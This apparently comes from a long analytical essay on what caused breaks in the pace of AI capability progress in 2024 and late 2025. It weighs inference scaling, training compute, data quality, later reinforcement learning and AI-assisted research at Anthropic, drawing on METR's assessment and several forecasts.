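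Token use has not risen by nearly that much. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 used about 75 million tokens on a standard set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, down from 120 million for GPT-5.4, and scored three points higher. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 used 35 to 40% more tokens than its predecessor, an increase that is also far too small.

Ord also argues that more reinforcement learning can't easily replace longer answers. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raises the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep, so Ord estimates that it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

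Epoch AI is sceptical of that figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and the charts contain few points. Better training methods can also make scores rise faster with compute. In one published comparison, scores rose more than twice as fast under a newer recipe as under GRPO, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did.

### Larger tasks or more spending per task

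AI agents working through long tasks use far more tokens than they did in 2024. Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that this can happen for two reasons. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Models may also cost more relative to a person doing the same task, and he reserves the term "inference scaling" for this.

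Suppose human labor costs $100 an hour. One model completes two-hour tasks for $10 each, and its successor completes ten-hour tasks for $50 each. Spending per task has grown fivefold but is still 5% of the human cost, so developers could repeat the improvement many times. If the successor instead cost $500 per task, that would be 50% of the human cost, and one more step like that would make it more expensive than a person.

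Greenblatt expects a model's time horizon to grow in proportion to spending at first and then level off. Better models stay in the proportional range for longer. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate his view but are not evidence for it.

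A reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon. Ord had looked at those costs, but they are hard to interpret. In the discussion of his post, Greenblatt pointed out that METR's cost curves show what an agent has achieved if someone cuts it off early. An agent that finishes an essential part of the task only near the end of its budget, as GPT-5 did, looks much worse at low cost than it would if it had planned for a smaller budget.

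### Would horizons still accelerate at a fixed budget?

Evaluators usually compare AI agents at a fixed level of spending (METR, 2026). Comparing agents with people requires measuring both costs in the same unit, such as dollars. A time horizon at, say, 10% of human cost would show whether the 2024 break depended on higher spending, but neither METR's usual horizon nor the ECI holds cost fixed relative to human cost.

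Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year overall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

What this means for time horizons depends on how cost rises with the length of a task. Greenblatt thinks that doubling the length may take eight times as much compute on some easily checked tasks once a model has left the proportional range:

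| Cost of a task twice as long | Increase in task length per year at a fixed budget | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 5 to 10 times | 4 to 5 months |
| 8 times as much | 1.7 to 2.2 times | 11 to 16 months |

In the proportional case, horizons would double in less than seven months, the doubling time in METR's original long-run trend, even if spending did not increase. In the other case, most of the recent growth would depend on larger budgets. The calculation also assumes that costs fall as quickly on software tasks as on mathematics problems. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may make costs appear to fall faster than they do.

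Even the proportional case wouldn't prove that progress accelerated at a fixed budget, because costs were also falling before 2024. Proving acceleration would require the same calculation for 2022 and 2023.

### Steady growth in training compute

Training compute is a poor explanation for the 2024 break, because there is no sign that it began to grow faster. Epoch AI's growth figure of 4.5 times a year describes a long-run trend. In May 2025 Greenblatt expected growth to slow to about 3.5 times a year, partly because companies couldn't keep lengthening their training runs. Apart from xAI's Grok 3, he saw no model in lasting use that had clearly been trained with much more compute than GPT-4.

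OpenAI's largest models even became smaller for a time. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 calculations. But Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

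One reason was a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and would have had to use around half of them for three months, when it also needed chips for customers and experiments. The other reason was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

Steady growth can't produce a break on its own because of how performance depends on compute. To a first approximation, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount of capability. If compute C starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g every year, then

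capability = a + b·log C = a + b·log C₀ + (b·log g)·t.

This is a straight line in time t with a slope of b·log g. The slope changes only if compute grows at a different rate or if b, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, changes.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) supports the assumption of smooth returns. On several common benchmarks, the logarithm of a model's accuracy followed a simple power law in the training budget when the ratio of training text to model size was held fixed. For a model that already answers most questions correctly, this means that each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the remaining errors.

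Compute would also have to grow implausibly fast to cause a break in the trend. For progress to be 1.85 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 13.5^1.85, or about 120, each year. If training methods kept improving at their old rate of threefold a year, training compute would have to grow about 40-fold a year.

Steady growth in compute may still have made the break in the trend possible. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was good enough to make productive use of written-out reasoning, which led the company to train models for it. Compute would then explain why reasoning models became feasible, though the new kind of training changed the slope. Developers can also get more from the same amount of compute by moving it to where it helps most, as they did when they expanded reinforcement learning.

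### Better data inside "algorithmic progress"

If training compute grew steadily, developers must have been getting more out of each unit. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls. A review by Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

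The available estimates are too imprecise to show a break. The intervals that the review collects for pretraining run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess for all training, including the later stages, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Greenblatt guessed about 4.5 times for the two years to May 2025. Comparing these guesses with the older estimate of threefold a year gives a rough speed-up:

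| Source of the estimate | Software progress per year | Growth in training compute per year | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Epoch AI estimates | 3 times | 4.5 times | 1 |
| Greenblatt | 4.5 times | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI's review | 10 times | 4.5 times | 1.5 |

The last figure would explain a large part of the break, while Greenblatt's would explain almost none of it. The older estimate also covers only improvements in predicting text, so some of the difference comes from counting more kinds of progress.

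Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides algorithmic progress into five parts: better learning algorithms, methods for handling longer texts, adjustments to particular hardware, better data, and new kinds of training such as RLVR. He thinks better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Hardware adjustments can only help so much, since no chip can exceed 100% of its capacity.

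He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction might consist of these factors:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
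| Adjustments to the hardware and set-up | 2.5 |

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational texts. Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total and did not measure them separately, so the table shows only that his account is possible.

Epoch AI's review reaches a similar view. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10 times a year, it rose about a million-fold between them. Their designs are quite similar, though, and better data could explain some of the gain that design changes don't. The review draws on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points to heavily filtered web text, synthetic data written by other models, and the large sums companies pay for expert-made examples.

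Some innovations also become more valuable as training runs grow. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the compute. A single invention could therefore keep raising measured efficiency for years, but only while training compute is growing. According to the review, capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, so better data is the likelier explanation for recent gains.

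### Could better data explain a break before o1?

Unlike written-out reasoning, better data could have helped models released before September 2024. The timing is also plausible. Once GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, developers had models good enough to write, filter and grade training text on a large scale, and models trained on the results could have appeared about a year later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, would fit this explanation as well as it fits early RLVR.

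The evidence for it is thin, however. Companies had been improving their data for years, and no public figures show a change of pace in 2023 or 2024. Much of the evidence for synthetic data also comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but this doesn't show that a new model can surpass the best existing one. Distilling the results of long reasoning into a model that answers quickly could produce such a model, though developers would have needed reasoning models first.

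GPT-4.5 also provides limited support for better data as an explanation, because its size could account for most of the 10-point rise that began in April 2024 among models without written-out reasoning. GPT-4.5 completed that rise, and Greenblatt describes it as perhaps the only model at the time with solidly 10 times more effective compute than before. At the pace before the break, a tenfold increase in effective compute was worth about 7 points.

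Researchers could test the explanation directly by training the same model, with the same compute, on the data developers used in each year from 2021 to 2025. A jump in scores between the 2023 and 2024 versions would be strong evidence that better data contributed to the speedup, but only the developers have the data needed to run this test.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the company's progress in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 predict text they have not seen. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p over all tokens in the test, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

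The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 Base on the same text with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The result put it at about the level of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert into a typical probability for the correct token:

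| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage. He reads OpenAI's perplexity chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better, which he attributes to its size. Scores improved steeply from GPT-5.3 on, in 2026.

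That is good evidence against faster pretraining as the cause of the 2024 break, at least at OpenAI. But OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average, an equally good model would score about 0.955 instead of 0.91. That would hide more than half of an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

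Better data could also have helped without lowering perplexity. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues used a small model to select training text for larger models, which then did better on practical tasks. Some selection methods that improved task results left text prediction unchanged or made it worse. Byrnes likewise expects better data to improve benchmark results and applications, but probably not perplexity. The flat stretch therefore doesn't rule out that OpenAI chose its data better in 2024.

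The steep fall in 2026 suggests that pretraining has sped up. Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that there is little test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have also cautioned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

Pretraining may have sped up, but the overall ECI frontier did not speed up to match by the end of August 2026. Better base models may have made up for shrinking gains from reinforcement learning, or code prediction may be only loosely related to the skills that the ECI measures. OpenAI attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, but it also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

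## AI assistance in AI research and the late-2025 break

AI models may also have begun to speed up the research behind their successors. To test a change to its training method, a team has to write the code, launch a small training run, watch it for faults, analyse the results and decide what to try next. If an AI agent handles most of the steps before that decision, the team can test more ideas each month and has more improvements ready for its next large model. That stronger model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Luisa Rodriguez explains this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

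### What limits the loop

When coding gets faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the mix of work stays the same, coding four times as fast makes the researcher 1.6 times as productive. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output.

Experiments also need chips. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough rule that combines the two:

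pace of progress = (researcher speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

If compute stays the same and researchers work twice as fast as before, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

A large speed-up also doesn't have to keep growing. Improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress accelerates only if each new model adds more to research than the growing difficulty takes away. For example, suppose the first of several equal improvements in capability takes six months:

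| Change with each step | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research 20% faster, problems 10% harder | 6 months | 5.5 months | 5.0 months | 4.6 months |
| Research 10% faster, problems 20% harder | 6 months | 6.5 months | 7.1 months | 7.8 months |

AI makes research faster at every step in both rows, but in the second row progress still slows down.

### Too late for the 2024 break

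The models of early 2024 were too weak to have caused that year's break. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a time horizon of about five minutes, which is enough to help with a short piece of code but not to run an experiment.

In early 2025, it was still doubtful that AI tools helped skilled programmers. METR found in a trial that the tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by about 20%, although the developers believed they had worked about 20% faster. METR's later data suggest that newer tools do speed developers up.

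Even under a generous assumption, AI assistance would explain little of the 2024 speed-up. If AI had made coding 20% faster that spring, and coding took half of researchers' time, they would have been 9% more productive overall. By Greenblatt's rule, progress would have been about 5% faster, but the measured speed-up on the ECI was 85%. Any help would also have taken months to show in finished models.

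AI models could already help to improve training data, but that doesn't require agents that can do research.

By late 2025, AI assistance had become a much more plausible cause of faster progress. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of more than five hours. The second break, in the pace of Anthropic's own models, is therefore the better test of whether AI assistance speeds up AI progress.

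### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, they interviewed about 15 staff and saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute and headcount, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models.

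METR measured the change in pace with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A later reanalysis puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break.

The estimate includes several models that the public has never used. METR calls the newest three Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. Adding them helped to raise the estimate above Anthropic's own recent figures:

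| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, range across methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The first three figures share most of their data, so a few high scores at the end of the series could explain why the speed-up seems to grow as newer models appear.

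*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights the fourth figure. We would expect the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 if Anthropic had partly been catching up. Its best model was a few points behind OpenAI's on the ECI in late 2024, and Claude Fable 5 held the record by June 2026, so Anthropic had to improve faster than the frontier over that period.

METR's researchers had not expected a large speed-up, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report. Because of diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute, a large speed-up would have required a remarkable increase in other inputs. Most of those who worked on the assessment now think the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though they still disagree among themselves. The translation also lists reasons the estimate could be too low: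 some growth rates may have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects.

METR confidently rules out only one rival cause, faster growth in training compute. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but that growth has not sped up. METR also saw no shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

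### The redacted evidence

Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes the detailed description of METR's data, the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning about AI's share of the speed-up.

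METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and many of them did. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. So access to the full report might not settle the question.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to know by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

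Anthropic's interests could influence that analysis in either direction. Evidence of fast progress may appeal to investors, and KSL reports that the company was planning to go public in November. But the same evidence could bring new obligations, because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development.

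In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

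### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. AI assistance is therefore a better explanation of the present pace than of the late-2025 break.

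Anthropic's figures on code allow a rough check. The company tracks how much code each contributor adds to its software, compared with the average for 2021 to 2024. A standard economic formula turns this into researcher productivity. If researchers spend half their time coding and get no faster at anything else, their output grows with the square root of the amount of code. Greenblatt's rule then gives the effect on the pace of progress if compute stays the same:

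| | Code per contributor | Researcher productivity | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The last column fits METR's account well. The effect is modest at the time of the break and close to METR's estimate by mid-2026. But the calculation treats every line of code as equally useful. AI models often write more lines than a person would for the same purpose, and because code now takes less effort to write, people build things they would once have skipped. If the newer code is 1.8 times as long for the same function, the final figure falls from 1.8 to 1.5. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis.

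Employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers who really worked 12 times as fast would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about double what METR measured. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The developers in METR's own trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

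Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold productivity gain, taken literally, would mean AI assistance is worth as much as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely for the Mythos models. A roughly threefold gain would be enough to explain METR's result.

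### Assistance and autonomous work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much research its models carry out with people only supervising. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they may contain systematic errors. Benjamin Todd has extrapolated from the figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His projection is based on only about six months of growth.

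The index began four months after the break in Anthropic's trend, and its first value was close to zero. If AI contributed to the break, it must therefore have done so by assisting researchers. Anthropic's staff described the current speed-up to METR in the same way. They said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although they saw "signs of life".

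A test in the August risk report that estimates how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers suggests some recent improvement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives Model 2's score as 62.8%. The earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

Results from other companies fit the loop less well. OpenAI also uses AI agents heavily in its research, but its internal version of the ECI has risen only slightly faster since August 2025 than the whole frontier did after the 2024 break. Google reported no significant acceleration of research from start to finish. Naam's evidence of slow progress on real research tasks includes little or nothing from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable detail.

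If AI assistance were the main cause of a doubling at one company, similar tools should have had a visible effect at the others too, perhaps with some delay, even if Anthropic uses its agents better than its competitors do.

Rodriguez also argues that AI is the cause because the speed-up has lasted. She says a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a single research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it has continued. The 2024 break weakens this argument, because the faster pace that began then has lasted about two years and AI assistance can't have started it. A new method can sustain a higher pace for a long time if developers keep finding ways to extend it.

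Hiring can also continue for years. METR published comments from 11 researchers. One of them ranked hiring first among the causes, and a second put it in the top two. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it did not involve AI.

### Did reinforcement learning arrive later at Anthropic?

The late-2025 break may have a cause other than AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. If so, both breaks may have come from reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later than OpenAI.

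Epoch AI estimated a 1.85-times speed-up at the frontier in 2024, close to METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. The explanation also accounts for why OpenAI shows no second break, and why METR finds a smaller speed-up when it includes other companies' models, since those had already moved to the faster pace. But the intervals are wide (1.3 to 3.1 and 1.5 to 2.8), so the match could easily be coincidence.

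The dates are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after o1-preview and eight months before the break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had reinforcement learning on coding tasks even earlier. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic adopted the method in 2024 or early 2025 but did not expand it enough to change the trend until later in 2025. Published information doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much compute it spends on reinforcement learning. METR saw the figures but could not publish them.

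METR's finding on compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company can shift compute to reinforcement learning while its total compute grows at the usual rate.

Company trends can differ from the total, as AI revenue shows. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times, and much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share. The ECI frontier would likewise steepen if a faster-improving company took the lead, even if no company had changed its pace.

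### A jump or a steeper slope

A single larger model may also account for part of the break. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first in a new class of models larger than Opus, which had been its largest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier.

Anthropic's own figures also show a jump. A line through its best models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the line. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research rather than AI assistance. At the time, it judged that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress.

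A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that a developer gets a one-time gain when it starts training a larger class of model. The commenter takes the result for Opus 4.7 as confirmation that Mythos had not sped up the development of the Opus models. The result is only weak evidence for this, because Opus 4.7 came too soon after Mythos Preview to benefit much from it.

A jump can look like a steeper trend when a fit uses two connected lines. Suppose progress had continued at 13.6 points a year after October 2025, with a single jump of 5.8 points halfway through the following year. If the models were spread evenly over that year, the best-fitting second line would rise about 1.5 times as steeply as the first. A jump alone would account for a large part of METR's estimate, though a ratio of 1.5 would lie at the bottom of METR's interval.

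The unreleased models are better evidence that a one-time jump isn't the whole explanation. After such a jump, later models should stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If they improved by 27 points a year, the gap would grow to about 12.5 points within six months. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

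dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and considers a combination more likely. A jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. If the change of slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow researchers time to benefit from the model, the factor is 1.69.

Two of the unreleased models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, may add less information than they seem to. Each has the same date as a public model, and dprkay infers that it also shares that model's pretraining. The two models in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

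METR's finding on compute also makes a large jump harder to explain. If training compute followed its usual trend, perhaps Mythos Preview was on that trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Or METR may mean only that compute didn't cause the change of slope.

The Opus models have since improved even faster than the Mythos models, at 34.8 points a year in dprkay's fit. Distillation from the Mythos models could explain part of this. The Opus models can't keep that pace for long unless the Mythos models also speed up, because their trend lines would soon cross.

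dprkay's tentative conclusion is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. The margins of error are wide enough that a single straight line, or a smoothly rising curve, might also describe the true scores.

### What each explanation predicts for the next year

The explanations lead to different forecasts for Anthropic's best models. With 15 AECI points a year as the old pace and 29 as the new one, they predict roughly the following:

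| Explanation | Gain over the next year | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | about 15 points | returns to the old pace |
| Later expansion of reinforcement learning | up to 29 points | steady, then slower as growth in that training runs out |
| Jump and steeper slope | 27 to 29 points | steady, unless a still larger model causes another jump |
| Growing help from AI | more than 29 points | keeps rising |

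The third row nearly matches a continuation of METR's trend, even though dprkay's speed-up factor is lower. The factor is lower because counting some of the recent gain as part of the jump makes the earlier line steeper, so a similar final pace is a smaller multiple of it. The two analyses therefore differ more in their estimates of past progress than in their projections for the next year.

A steady pace of 29 points would also fit AI assistance that had stopped growing. Only a further rise in the pace would favour the full loop. For example, if the pace climbed from two to three times its old value over the year, the gain would be about 38 points and the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially.

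The timing of the slowdown in the second row depends on how much of Anthropic's compute already goes to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower progress across the field in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. dprkay suspects the share may already be too high to double again. If so, this explanation predicts a slowdown at Anthropic fairly soon.

Growing AI assistance could run into practical limits. At OpenAI, token spending by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. dprkay estimates that even if the real cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable. The number of researchers may be growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year, but it could also be a limit because companies can't train new experts quickly.

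Forecasts of automated AI research depend heavily on which explanation is right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described the loop in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz considers a twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of that timeline. Other forecasters had expected much less, including Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

The cause of the speed-up matters more to such forecasts than its exact size. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, it adds about 0.7 times the old pace under METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, and 0.5 times under dprkay's estimate of 1.63. If that contribution doubled every six months and nothing else changed, progress attributable to AI would reach three times the old total pace in about 12 months under METR's estimate and 16 under dprkay's. There would be little reason to expect such doubling if the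 speed-up came mainly from reinforcement learning or a larger model.
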